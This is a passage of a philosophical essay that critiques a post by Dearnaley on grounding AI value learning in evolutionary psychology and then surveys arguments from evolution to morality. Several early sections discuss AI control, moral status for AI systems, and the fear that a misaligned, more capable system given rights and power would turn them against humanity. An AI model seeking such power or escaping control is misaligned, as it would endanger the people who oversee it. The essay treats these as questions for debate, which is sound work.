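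He was much more careful in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which he posted on 23 December 2025. The post concerns value learning, a proposal to have AI systems find out what people value and act on it. Dearnaley suggests telling them that human values are the preferences people have as a result of evolution. Near the beginning he explains what he means by "should":

- **Descriptive.** Unless he specifies otherwise, "should" means that humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge as if one should.
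- **Evolutionary.** The strategy tends to increase an individual's inclusive fitness under the relevant conditions.
- **Engineering.** Customers will be happier with this design.

He adds that he will also recommend against some maladaptive behaviour, and calls this prudential or "instrumental" advice rather than a normative prescription.

These labels make several passages clearer. For instance, he considers uploads, which would be copies of human minds running on computers, and writes that a society "should (in the descriptive and evolutionary optimum senses)" give moral weight to any upload that belongs to it. The labels show that he is predicting what people would think and claiming that the practice would improve the society's fitness. Someone who disagrees knows whether to look for evidence about opinions or about fitness, whereas without the labels they might have argued with him about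 whether uploads have souls.

But Dearnaley labels only "should" and "ought", and other words in the post are just as ambiguous. He writes that AI control, which means restraining and monitoring AI systems that might be hostile, is "morally justified", and that restraining such a system is morally comparable to defending oneself against a mosquito. He introduces this with "within this viewpoint" and gives as the reason that "your society" assigns the system no moral weight, so he may be reporting a society's norm. But he imagined the society in which everyone thinks this way, and its members evolved alongside aligned AI systems. He says the intuitions of people alive today are unclear on the matter. For a reader today, "morally justified" is easier to take as a verdict than as a report.

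"Maladaptive" can shift from meaning "lowers fitness" to meaning "bad for the person" within one sentence. Dearnaley offers as a statement of biological fact that eating too much sugar and dying of diabetes "is maladaptive — and thus also clearly a bad idea". It is clearly a bad idea because people suffer and lose years of life, but that doesn't follow from its effect on fitness. Diet-related diabetes usually kills people after they have had their children, so it may lower their fitness very little. Using contraception may lower fitness far more, yet it is a good idea for many people.

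The word "group" also changes meaning. Dearnaley traces fairness to a compromise among people who lived together in small bands, each of whom counted. He then says that in a society that trades across the globe, the group is "every member of the human species", and to some extent dogs and cats. A commenter objected that concern for all humanity is "a late and strange development", and that evolved values are more likely to favour one's own tribe. Dearnaley replied that nuclear weapons and the risk of extinction make it intelligent to treat the whole species as the tribe. That is a sensible reason to widen our concern, but it is a reason to change an evolved value, and it does not come from the theory of how fairness evolved.

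Some of his labels give a word two senses at once. He writes that developers can train AI systems to be aligned and therefore "should (in both the evolutionary and engineering senses of the word)". Evidence that customers want aligned systems doesn't show that such systems raise anyone's fitness, but a reader may accept both claims on the evidence for one. A writer who wants labels to prevent equivocation can give each use a single label and write the sentence out in full. The writer also has to do this for "justified", "error", "bad idea" and any other word that can express approval or blame.

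### Moral concern for AI systems as a "category error"

The ambiguity matters most in the post's argument that aligned AI systems are not moral patients. Dearnaley argues that moral concern evolved among social animals because those that treated one another fairly could cooperate to their mutual benefit. It suited dealings with other evolved beings, which have interests of their own and cannot be redesigned to lack them. An AI system did not evolve and has no fitness, and if alignment is possible, developers can build it to care only about human wellbeing. Treating such a system as a moral patient therefore applies this strategy where it doesn't fit, which Dearnaley calls a "maladaptive category error".

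He compares it to trying to quench one's thirst at a mirage. He thinks that when the system is much more capable than people, the error could lead to human extinction, because people would give the system rights and power that it could use against them.

Dearnaley thinks moral concern for silicon machines would not be a mistake if engineers had bred them to compete and reproduce in the physical world, because the machines would then have evolved interests. He extends this concern to uploads, because their motives are human. In the comments, he also cautiously supported giving moral weight to poorly aligned systems of roughly human ability that behave like people, if developers cannot make safer ones.

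His argument gives some support to the claim that concern for an aligned AI system would not raise human fitness. If the system will help people however they treat it, they gain nothing by treating it fairly. In that sense, moral concern for it would be a misfire. But "category error" usually means describing a thing in terms that cannot apply to it, as in asking what colour Tuesday is. If AI systems were moral non-patients in that way, anyone who worried about their suffering would be talking nonsense.

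The adoptive parents show why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Their feelings may do nothing for their fitness, yet the child needs care as much as any other. The comparison with a mirage fails for a similar reason. A thirsty traveller wants water and finds sand, so he is mistaken by his own standard. Someone who cares about an AI system wants it not to suffer. She is mistaken only if it can't suffer, and whether it evolved matters only as evidence of whether it can.

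Dearnaley can conclude that only evolved beings merit moral concern only if the conditions in which a capacity evolved limit what it may properly be applied to. This is not true of capacities in general. People presumably evolved the ability to count because it helped them keep track of things like fruit and companions, but astronomers can count stars without making a category error.

Other writers base moral status on different features. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses minds that have conscious experiences but never feel good or bad, and minds with sophisticated agency but no experience at all. People disagree about whether experience, feeling or agency matters, but a constructed system might have any of them, and an evolved organism such as a tree might have none.

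Dearnaley sets consciousness and suffering aside in a footnote, arguing that evolution depends only on how a being responds and how far others can control it. This is reasonable for predicting which strategies will spread. But it leaves open whether suffering matters morally, and people who think it does are not making a prediction about strategies.

In the same footnote, Dearnaley makes a different kind of argument, a moral one that has little to do with evolution. He suggests that a being without autonomy or purposes of its own has no independent claim to moral weight, and that any weight belongs to whoever gave it its purposes. Readers can assess this on moral grounds, though he gives it only a few lines. He would need to explain why purposes that come from a designer count for less than purposes that come from genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses either.

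Dearnaley also relies on what an aligned AI system would want. In the discussion of *The stakes of AI moral status*, he wrote that an AI system will decline moral patienthood "if, and only if" it is aligned, and he suggested using this as a test of alignment. His example is the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants diners to eat it and tells them so. A commenter pointed out that a system might decline rights and still be misaligned in some other way. Declining rights is also different from having no interests. A woman who has learned from childhood to put her husband's comfort before her own health may sincerely refuse help, and most people would think her interests still count. If an AI system had no interests, its refusal would not be needed as evidence. If it had some, the fact that its designers made it ignore them would not settle whether others may ignore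 them too.

A commenter on the December post asked about a computer emulation of a human mind belonging to an entirely new person who had never had a biological body. Such a person would have human feelings without having descended from anyone. Dearnaley could count her as a moral patient because her nature copies an evolved one. But he also says that language models trained on human writing display human drives, and that this doesn't make them moral patients because they only simulate people. So he needs a way to tell a copied mind from a simulated one. The obvious tests are whether the mind has experiences or has its own aims, but his evolutionary criterion was supposed to make such questions unnecessary.

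### Advice that begins with "if"

After making the argument, Dearnaley strongly recommends that readers not treat capable AI systems as moral patients or advocate that society do so. He adds in brackets, for philosophers, that this is prudential advice and not a normative claim. In an exchange that continued into January 2026, a commenter called the advice "obnoxious" and said the note in brackets made it worse. The commenter argued that a sentient being's suffering matters, "full stop", and that any argument over who counts as a moral patient is already normative, and told Dearnaley to "just own it".

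Dearnaley replied that "if you do X, then everyone will die" is a statement of fact. From it he derived "if you don't want everyone to die, then don't do X", which he called advice but still not normative. He said he had deliberately left out the premise that everyone's dying is wrong, and expected about 99.9 per cent of readers to supply it themselves. An alien who wanted to wipe out humanity could accept the same facts and do X.

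He is right about sentences of this form. "If you want to catch the nine o'clock train, leave now" gives information about trains and walking times. A person can accept it without wanting to travel, and the speaker takes no position on whether the journey is worthwhile. Similarly, a doctor and a poisoner can use the same table of lethal doses for different ends.

The first difficulty is whether the conditional is true when X is treating AI systems as moral patients. The commenter thought it was not, and suggested giving any such system some moral weight but no power, through a single right to have its data stored safely until people know how to look after it. Dearnaley had no problem with this plan if it could be made to work. In that case, people could grant moral weight to an AI system and survive. He fears that they will hand power to a misaligned system far more intelligent than themselves,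 and someone can oppose that while still caring whether the system suffers. His own comparison to societies locking up incurable serial killers supports this, because most people who approve of locking them up also think that guards must not torture them.

Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so Dearnaley can reasonably expect agreement on that goal. But advice to avoid X follows only if survival matters more than whatever X would achieve. It probably does when the danger is human extinction. When an AI system is too weak to harm anyone, as he says less capable ones are, the goal of survival gives people little reason either to grant it moral weight or to refuse. They then have to decide by some other goal, such as preventing suffering or saving money, and evolutionary psychology doesn't determine which one.

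Prudential advice also leaves out anyone whose interests differ from those of the person receiving it. An adviser might have told a plantation owner in 1800, "If you want to keep your profits, don't free your slaves." The advice could have been sound about profits, but it was no help in deciding whether keeping slaves was permissible. Dearnaley would say that an aligned AI system is nothing like a slave, because it has no interests that conflict with its owner's. He may be right, but this is part of what he and the commenter disagree about, and advice addressed only to humans assumes his view.

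Finally, Dearnaley did not keep his claims conditional. The recommendation in his post has no "if" clause, and in the comments he wrote that he had "a duty" to point out the danger and warned the commenter about "aiding and abetting" the death or enslavement of every human being. When the commenter objected to his calling this advice, he described it as "first of all, don't kill everyone" and called it "a very basic moral precept". Hardly anyone would dispute this precept, but it is a normative claim, so the commenter was right on this point.

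## The missing premise between evolutionary facts and moral conclusions

Dearnaley left out the premise that it would be wrong for everyone to die because he expected nearly every reader to supply it. Writers who argue from evolution to morality often leave out a premise that far fewer readers would accept. In its shortest form, the argument is that an act was selected against, so it is wrong:

1. Natural selection acted against sibling incest.
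2. So sibling incest is wrong.

A person can accept line 1 and reject line 2 without contradiction. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, only if we add a bridge premise such as "whatever natural selection acts against is wrong". But this premise is a normative claim, and evidence about inbreeding doesn't support it.

### Hume's objection and Moore's

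In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs and then, without explanation, start to say what people ought to do. He thought "ought" expressed "some new relation or affirmation", so a writer who introduced it should explain how it followed from statements without it. Historians disagree about whether he was stating a law of logic or more interested in how people first acquire moral ideas. Either way, an author can answer him by stating the missing premise and defending it.

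In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected to bridge premises that define "good" as something like "pleasant" or "more evolved". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought goodness was a simple property, like yellowness, which nobody can define by listing its parts. His open-question argument, which a commenter raised against Dearnaley, is that someone who understands all the words can still sensibly ask whether more evolved conduct is good. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "more evolved".

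In *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014) distinguish Hume's objection to these inferences from Moore's. If Hume is right, no argument from "is" to "ought" is valid without a bridge premise. Adding one can make the argument valid, but if Moore is right, the premise will never be true.

Moore's argument applies only to definitions, so it doesn't refute every bridge premise. Someone who says that pain is bad need not think that "bad" means "painful", and Moore himself thought that friendship and the enjoyment of beauty were good. A person could likewise propose "whatever lowers fitness is wrong" as a moral principle. Neither Hume's argument nor Moore's refutes that principle, but the person still has to give a moral reason for accepting it.

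Moral naturalists, who think that moral properties are natural properties, also have a reply to Moore. Two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, so goodness might be a natural property even if no definition of "good" mentions it. But this reply gives no reason to think that goodness is fitness.

It is also compatible with Hume's point about logic. "This glass contains water, so it contains H₂O" is invalid unless we add the chemical discovery that water is H₂O as a premise. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), the philosopher Charles Pigden separates claims about logic, meaning and reality that writers often confuse. He argues that moral conclusions may fail to follow logically from non-moral premises even if moral words mean the same as some natural ones. Moral words may also have their own meanings even if there are no separate moral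 properties. A naturalist can therefore agree with Hume about logic and with Moore about meaning.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed that the usual statement of Hume's point about logic is false, even though the point looks obvious. Pigden (2025) gives a simplified version of Prior's argument in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*.

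Suppose that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either–or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is. If this sentence counts as a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it doesn't, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. Either way, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises.

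Prior's arguments don't help anyone prove a moral claim. The fact about tea gives no reason to believe the claim about shooting. Nobody can combine the two arguments either, since one requires tea-drinking to be common and the other requires it not to be. Similarly, a biologist could infer from "incest lowers fitness" that either incest lowers fitness or incest is wrong. To get from there to "incest is wrong", she would have to deny the fact she started with.

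Logicians have therefore tried to restate Hume's claim so that Prior's examples no longer refute it. Pigden's version relies on substitution. In the argument from common tea-drinking, replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" leaves the argument valid, so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. Pigden proves that the same is true whenever moral words appear in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises. In *Substance, Content, Taxonomy and Consequence*, he calls such conclusions formally but not substantively moral. On his view, this limit isn't special to "ought", since one also can't validly derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

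Russell's version, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, depends on what happens to a sentence when moral standards change and everything else stays the same. Following standard practice in logic, she represents the possibilities as a set of worlds and counts some of them as ideal. "People ought to keep promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. Changing which worlds are ideal can make that sentence false, but it cannot affect whether tea-drinking is common in England. Russell calls a sentence normative if such a change can turn it from true to false.

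Russell's proof starts by supposing that some factual premises and a normative conclusion are all true, and that a change in the ideal worlds would make the conclusion false. The premises would still be true after the change, so they can be true while the conclusion is false, and the argument is invalid. The proof fails only if the premises make the conclusion true whichever worlds are ideal, and Russell makes this an exception to her law. The argument from common tea-drinking falls under the exception, because the fact about tea makes the "either–or" sentence true whatever the standards are. The argument from uncommon tea-drinking does not need the exception, because its premises, taken together, are already normative by her test.

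The exception also covers the inference from "nobody can do this" to "nobody is obliged to do it", because an act that occurs in no possible world occurs in no ideal world. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, had argued that Hume's law is false because "this is necessary" entails "this is obligatory". Russell accepts such inferences and limits the law to allow for them. This doesn't help the evolutionary argument about incest, because incest is possible, and a change in the moral standards could change whether it is wrong without changing the history of selection.

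Pigden warns against concluding from these proofs that moral claims are not factual or cannot be true. Russell proves in much the same way that statements about the past do not entail substantive statements about the future. The fact that the sun has risen every day so far does not guarantee that it will rise tomorrow, but this doesn't show that statements about tomorrow are neither true nor false. People also have excellent evidence that the sun will rise. Perhaps facts about evolution could likewise be evidence for a moral conclusion without proving it.

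### Evidence that falls short of proof

Quintelier and Zijlstra think that many inferences from "is" to "ought" are defeasible, meaning that their premises support their conclusions but new information could undo that support. If a flower looks red, it is reasonable to conclude that it is red. Someone who then learns that it is a daisy under a red lamp should withdraw the conclusion, though the original inference was a good one.

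Quintelier and Zijlstra take their examples from psychology. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that more intelligent people were more likely to reason logically in a certain task, and took this to suggest that people ought to reason logically in it. Mike Oaksford and J. Sellen pointed out that people high in schizotypy, a set of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, were more likely to reason logically in another task. By a similar inference, people ought not to reason logically in that task. If intelligence and schizotypy were both associated with logical reasoning in a single task, researchers would have to reconsider whether people ought to reason logically in it. Quintelier and Zijlstra conclude that critics should judge these inferences by the standards for defeasible reasoning, instead of objecting that they are not proofs.

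This is a fair account of what the psychologists meant, but it concerns good reasoning rather than right and wrong. Anyone who extends it to evolution has to show that the premise supports the conclusion. Looking red is evidence of being red because most things that look red are red, and people can check this in daylight. Similarly, "selection acted against it" would be evidence that an act is wrong only if selection acted against wrong acts more often than against permissible ones.

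Suppose someone lists 100 kinds of act and judges 20 of them wrong and 80 permissible. She then finds that selection disfavours 12 of the wrong ones and 40 of the permissible ones. Selection disfavours most of the wrong acts, but only 12 of the 52 acts it disfavours are wrong. That is 23 per cent, hardly more than the 20 per cent on the whole list. To do this test, she had to judge which acts were wrong without consulting evolution. If the link had been strong, she could have used it as a guide in unclear cases.

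Clavien similarly argues for a looser standard of proof. She agrees with the philosopher James Rachels that facts can help justify a moral judgement without logically implying it, as long as they are among the best available reasons for accepting it. She adds that no moral theory can ultimately justify its starting points, so it would be unfair to demand this of evolutionary ethics alone. But utilitarians can at least say why happiness seems worth having, and defenders of an evolutionary bridge premise likewise need to say why fitness, or something close to it, matters morally.

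### Whether lowering fitness makes an act wrong

Contraception and lifelong celibacy lower fitness, but neither is wrong for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest who gave up his life in a concentration camp to save a fellow prisoner. Neither his celibacy nor his death helped spread his genes, but people admire him for how he died.

Conquest can raise the conqueror's fitness and still be wrong, as with Genghis Khan. A defender of the fitness standard could reply that the victims' fitness counts too, and that conquest lowers it. But lowering someone's fitness does not always wrong them. For example, a woman who chooses one suitor over another may lower the rejected man's fitness without wronging him.

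The argument about incest depends on the claim that whatever lowers fitness is wrong, and contraception is a counterexample. Conquest is a counterexample to a different claim, that whatever raises fitness is permissible, which someone might use to defend aggression or male dominance.

A defender might narrow the premise so that it condemns incest but not contraception, for instance by saying that it is wrong to conceive a child whose fitness will be low. However, some infertile men can have a son only if a doctor injects their sperm into an egg, and the son may inherit the infertility. A son who inherits it will have low fitness unless a doctor helps him too, but he can live as long and as happily as anyone else. Most people would see no wrong in conceiving him, though they might object if his parents knew he would have a painful and fatal illness. Suffering makes the difference, and a premise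 about suffering doesn't need to mention fitness.

### Progress, the gene pool and the good of the community

Herbert Spencer's bridge premise was that evolution leads to what is morally better. He used it to oppose aid to the weak, writing that "to aid the bad in multiplying" was like deliberately giving our descendants "a multitude of enemies". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning with the example of a man who is starving because he is ill, old and poor. On this reasoning, others ought not to help him because natural selection will ensure the survival of the fittest. Even if the survival of the fittest is good, this is a strange argument, because if selection will ensure it anyway, nobody needs to withhold food. Feeding a man who is too old to have more children will also usually make little difference to what the next generation inherits.

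Spencer's premise also misdescribes evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought evolution was directed towards a greater "totality of life", by which he meant longer lives with richer thought, feeling and action. Darwin's theory implies no such direction. Some cave fish, for example, have lost the eyes their ancestors had, because eyes are no use in the dark.

But suppose evolution did lead to the peaceful and happy societies Spencer expected. He identified goodness with pleasure, so by his own standard those societies would be good because their members were happy. We would have the same reason to want them if evolution were leading somewhere else.

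In *On Human Nature* (1978), Edward O. Wilson proposed starting instead from the survival of human genes in a common pool over the generations. He reasoned that each person is a temporary combination of genes from this pool, and that those genes soon mix back into it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected by imagining a catastrophe after which the pool will survive only if two people have a child, and one of them refuses. If people must do whatever the gene pool's survival requires, the other person should force the one who refuses. Anyone who thinks rape would be wrong even then has to reject the principle, at least as one that overrides all others.

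Wilson did not treat the survival of the gene pool as the only value, since he also proposed universal human rights. But if rights can override that survival, people need a further moral reason to decide when they do. The principle also doesn't help with most ordinary questions. One sibling couple poses no threat to the genes of several billion people, so their incest would be permissible by this standard. For many other acts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody could tell whether they make long-term survival more likely.

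In 1986, the historian of science Robert Richards proposed a view closer to ordinary morality. As Clavien describes it, our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives that regularly competed with one another, and selection gave them a disposition to act for the good of their community. Richards identified the moral good with altruism, meaning the promotion of the community's good. He concluded that because evolution has made people moral beings of this kind, they ought to act for the good of the community.

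Richards defended the moral "ought" by comparing it with the "ought" in "lightning has struck, so thunder ought to follow". On this view, "ought" marks the connection between a set of natural conditions and their result. But this "ought" only expresses a prediction, as in Quintelier and Zijlstra's example that the streets ought to be wet because it is raining. They distinguish it from the "ought" that tells people what to do. If the streets are dry, the only error is the speaker's. A man who abandons his community when it needs him, however, may have done wrong even if everyone predicted it.

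Clavien also raises Moore's objection. If "morally good" just meant "promotes the community's good", the term would no longer be prescriptive, and there would be little left to settle through moral reflection. She thinks one can still make the looser claim that moral goodness has something to do with cooperation and concern for other people's interests. That claim is plausible but too vague to settle a disputed case.

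Richards's premise could also justify harming outsiders. If selection favoured concern for one's own group because groups competed, a successful raid on a neighbouring group could serve the community's good. Richards could extend the community to all of humanity, but he would need a moral reason, because the competition he describes was between communities.

Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, tries to supply such a reason. He argues that Aristotle, Kant and Mill all began with a factual claim about what has intrinsic value for every human being. From an evolutionary perspective, he says, what has intrinsic value for an organism is whatever benefits its fitness. Kin selection, reciprocity and group selection make some other organisms valuable to it too, and in humans cultural selection extends this to everyone.

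Felis is right that older theories also rest on claims about what is valuable to people. But Mill's claim that people value happiness is easier to accept than the claim that fitness is what is valuable to them. A couple who decide against having children, and never regret it, do not seem to have lost what was most valuable to them. The extension to everyone has a further problem, because cultural selection may explain why people came to care about strangers, but it does not show that this concern is good. Felis himself makes the same point about fairness when he says that showing that people value it does not show that it is good.

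Some writers propose a different bridge premise, that morality has a function and that acts are wrong when they defeat that function. This premise raises separate questions about what functions are.

### An agent that should seek net gain

Another way to get a "should" from biology is to argue that anyone who acts has a certain aim. A chess player, for example, should protect her king because trying to avoid checkmate is part of playing chess. Philosophers call such a view constitutive because the aim is part of what makes something an agent.

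Kypreos (2026) takes this approach in *From Negentropy to Norms*. Living things must keep using energy to maintain their organisation, and selection tends to eliminate behaviour that uses resources without helping them survive. Kypreos infers that all genuine action aims at some gain for the agent. He defines gain as any improvement the agent perceives in its own state, including the satisfaction of helping someone else. He concludes that an agent should do whatever it expects to bring the greatest net gain, as long as the gain exceeds the loss by enough to allow for uncertainty.

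Kypreos answers Hume by saying that the "ought" in his theory is not a moral one. It states what an agent should do given its aim, and does not establish that any act is morally forbidden. He answers Moore by saying that he is describing how agents represent things as good or bad, not defining goodness. Both replies are consistent, but they mean that his theory cannot get us from evolutionary facts to a moral conclusion. For example, a conqueror who expects to gain more than he loses from an invasion "should" invade, in Kypreos's sense, and his victims can accept this and still condemn the invasion.

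The theory has a difficulty even as an account of practical advice, because Kypreos also holds that agents always choose the option they expect to bring the greatest net gain. If so, no agent can ever fail to choose as it should, and a rule that nobody can break gives no guidance to someone deciding what to do. Telling a chess player not to leave her king exposed is useful because she can leave it exposed.

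### Evolutionary facts beside a stated moral premise

Evolution is still relevant to ethics, because facts that alone imply nothing about what people ought to do can imply a great deal when combined with a moral premise. In 2003 David Sloan Wilson (not the Wilson who wrote *Sociobiology*), Eric Dietrich and Anne Clark argued that evolutionary psychologists misuse the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" to cut off legitimate discussion of the ethical implications of their work. The philosopher Michael Ruse once joked that students had only to murmur "the magical phrase" to get full marks on evolutionary ethics. The phrase is also the wrong name for the mistake people usually have in mind, since, as Felis notes, Moore coined it for a different, though related, problem.

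One legitimate use of biological facts is to show that an act has harmful side effects. An argument against incest could run like this:

1. It is wrong to expose a child to a serious risk of illness without a good reason.
2. Children of a brother and sister face a serious risk of illness.
3. So it is wrong for a brother and sister to conceive a child without a good reason.

Now that line 1 is explicit, readers can test it on other cases. The argument does not apply to siblings who cannot conceive, but it may apply to an unrelated couple who know that they both carry the same harmful recessive gene, since each of their children has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies. Someone who thinks it is acceptable for this couple to have children has to revise line 1, say what counts as a good reason, or explain how the siblings differ. The argument also doesn't depend on the history of selection,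 because the risk to the children would be just as good a reason to avoid incest if selection had never acted against it.

Some actions cause natural selection as a side effect. Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, which is viral, but they kill susceptible bacteria in the patient's body and leave resistant ones to multiply. A doctor who accepts that she should not endanger other patients for no benefit therefore has a reason not to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. This argument relies on a fact about natural selection without assuming that whatever selection favours is good.

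Evolutionary facts can also limit what morality may demand. People have no obligation to do what they cannot do, as Russell allows. Clavien cites the philosopher Owen Flanagan's advice that a moral theory should prescribe only what is possible for creatures like us. For example, if evolution had made parents incapable of caring as much for strangers' children as for their own, they would have no duty to do so. But most findings about evolved tendencies show that something is difficult or unusual, not impossible. Many people keep vows of celibacy, even though sexual desire has one of the clearest evolutionary explanations of any desire.

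In one dispute about moral progress, both sides accept the same biology but reach different conclusions because their values differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers think evolution has left people able to care mainly about relatives and members of their own group. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell call those who use this idea to oppose cosmopolitan reforms "evoconservatives". Those they call "evoliberals" accept the same idea but think concern for outsiders is important enough to justify looking for ways to change human nature with biotechnology. The two groups disagree about whether wider concern is worth such a drastic step.

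Buchanan and Powell reject the biological premise that both groups share. They think people evolved tendencies towards both exclusion and inclusion, and that signs of threat from outsiders, such as disease or competition, bring out the tendency to exclude. If they are right, a government that wants its citizens to treat foreigners fairly has a reason to reduce such threats and correct false reports of them. A politician who wants to stir up hostility could use the same theory to justify creating such threats or spreading false reports of them.

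## Using the function of morality as a standard for judging moral codes

Someone who denies that low fitness makes an act wrong may still look to evolution for a standard. The function of a trait or practice is the effect that explains why it exists, because selection favoured it for having that effect. An argument from function runs as follows:

1. Morality exists because it did a certain job for our ancestors, such as helping them live together.
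2. Anything that has a job can do it well or badly.
3. So a moral code is better or worse depending on how well it does morality's job.

Judging a moral code by how well it serves the function of morality is more plausible than judging each act by its effect on fitness. Most people would agree that a code is bad if it keeps a community in constant feuds.

### A heart that ought to pump

Doctors judge hearts in a similar way. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so a heart ought to pump, and one that only flutters is defective. This "ought" is a comparison between a thing and what things of its kind exist to do. It is not a prediction, because a heart ought to pump even when the doctor expects it to stop, and it is not a moral demand, because nobody thinks a failing heart has done wrong.

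A functional "ought" doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help. The hooks on a pork tapeworm's head hold it to its host's gut, and hooks that fail to grip are defective, but the host has no reason to want them to grip. People want their hearts to pump because they want to live. Likewise, someone who learns what function morality served can still ask whether that function is worth serving.

### Kitcher's account of progress and truth

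Philip Kitcher developed the most detailed theory of this kind in his 2011 book *The Ethical Project*. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) starts from the social life of our ape-like ancestors. He thinks they were psychological altruists, animals that adjust their wishes, emotions and intentions to those they perceive in others, without expecting a later reward. This let them live in mixed groups, as chimpanzees and bonobos do, but their altruism was limited. An animal might share food with an ally and ignore a hungry rival. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when a group member does not respond to another's clearly perceivable wishes. These failures caused fights, and the animals had to spend so much time making peace that their groups stayed small.

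Humans found a better remedy once they could give themselves commands. At first, people may have held back from a tempting act only because they feared the consequences. Later they discussed rules, and Kitcher thinks the earliest were probably commands to share and not to start fights. Groups gave people other motives to obey, such as pride, solidarity and fear of unseen gods. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher adds that people have been making such rules for at least 50,000 years. For most of that time, he believes, they did so in small bands, on roughly equal terms because each band needed every adult's cooperation. He claims to have good evidence for some parts of this history, and offers the others only as accounts of how a change could have happened.

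Kitcher concludes that the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures. He calls ethics a social technology and compares it with transport, which began as a way to reach places more easily and quickly. Cars and aircraft served that purpose but created a need for roads, signals and safety inspections, so transport acquired new functions. Similarly, rules about sharing encouraged people to produce more and divide up the work. People with specialised roles came to want more than food and safety, so helping them develop their talents became another function of ethics.

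Moral progress, on this theory, means performing these functions more fully and efficiently. People can improve a moral code without having an ideal one in mind, just as engineers can improve transport without an ideal system in mind. But functions may conflict, as speed and safety do on the roads. For Kitcher, a change can be progress even if it serves some functions less well than before, but a gain in one function does not by itself make a change progress. He thinks people have to discuss which combination of gains and losses is best.

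Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of moral progress, whereas many philosophers would say that progress consists in replacing false moral beliefs with true ones. For Kitcher, "It is wrong to start violence" is true if the rule "don't start violence" entered a code through a progressive change and would survive an indefinite series of further progressive changes. It is not enough for a rule to have lasted a long time, because a powerful class may have protected it. If two traditions could both keep improving forever without agreeing on some question, neither answer is true.

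### What the test implies about slavery

The buyer and seller of a slave can see that she doesn't want to be sold, but they go ahead anyway. This is an altruism failure, and a code that permits slavery permits such failures. Abolition forbade them, so it was progress by Kitcher's test. If the ban would also survive all later progressive changes, it is true that slavery is wrong.

Abolition frustrated the wishes of slave owners, but Kitcher does not have to count this as another altruism failure, because he holds that a group must decide which desires to endorse and which to reject as "contaminated". An owner's wish to control another person is an obvious candidate for rejection, since he can satisfy it only by overriding nearly everything she wants.

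Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave. Woolman did so but felt uneasy, and he spent most of his adult life campaigning for abolition. Kitcher denies that Woolman had discovered a moral fact. Röntgen discovered X-rays because he saw a screen glow, but Woolman had seen only what thousands of untroubled people had also seen. He started a conversation about whether ignoring a slave's wishes was an altruism failure. Most of his contemporaries thought it was not, and the clergyman Cotton Mather had even thought it a duty to acquire slaves.

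By this test, therefore, slavery is wrong only if slaves are among the people whose wishes call for a response, which was the point in dispute. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that questions about moral status come first, because they determine whose desires count. He adds that a code can give some weight to everyone's wishes and still be extremely unequal. For instance, a law might let owners keep their slaves but require them to provide food and rest. Abolition would remedy more altruism failures than this law, but the owners would lose more, and the function of ethics alone does not determine how to weigh their losses against the failures remedied.

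### Moral beliefs as a guide to cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, defend a related standard. They argue that moral facts are facts about which norms support cooperation. Suppose the people of a fishing village think it fine for everyone to catch as much as they can. If the stock then collapses, their norm was a bad one, whatever they believed about it. Sterelny and Fraser count a moral rule as true if it belongs to a near-optimal set of norms, rather than defining truth by progress. Members of a group that adopted such a set would gain a great deal from cooperating and would share the gains fairly enough that almost everyone had an incentive to continue. The best set depends on the group's size and way of life, and there may be more than one.

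On this view, a whole society can be wrong about morality, which Dearnaley's account of "ought" made hard to explain. The view also avoids Moore's objection, because Sterelny and Fraser think the link between what is right and what is good for cooperation is something people could discover about moral facts, not the meaning of "right".

Sterelny and Fraser also think people's moral beliefs evolved partly to track these facts. People notice how their acts affect those they care about, and can see how life turns out for neighbours with different norms. Groups whose norms support cooperation also tend to do better than others. Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that if cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment, people would judge cruelty differently.

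Sterelny and Fraser compare moral beliefs with ancient astronomy. Mediterranean sailors were wrong about what the planets were and how they moved, but they could still navigate by the stars. Beliefs about witches had no such use, since burning witches never prevented a crop failure. Moral beliefs, like the astronomy, contain errors, but they help people choose trustworthy partners and improve life in their families and workplaces. But people also have reasons to share their neighbours' moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. In a community that forbids men to talk to women, a man who sees nothing wrong with talking to them will seem strange and unreliable. Sterelny and Fraser therefore claim to vindicate moral thinking only in part.

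One difficulty is that some acts seem wrong even though they don't affect cooperation. It would be wrong to torture a dying hermit for fun, though nobody depends on his help. Sterelny and Fraser can reply that the rule against inflicting severe pain for fun probably belongs to the best set of norms, and that it covers the hermit too. But a rule with an exception for hermits might support cooperation just as well, and most people would still reject the exception.

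### Whether a function gives anyone a reason

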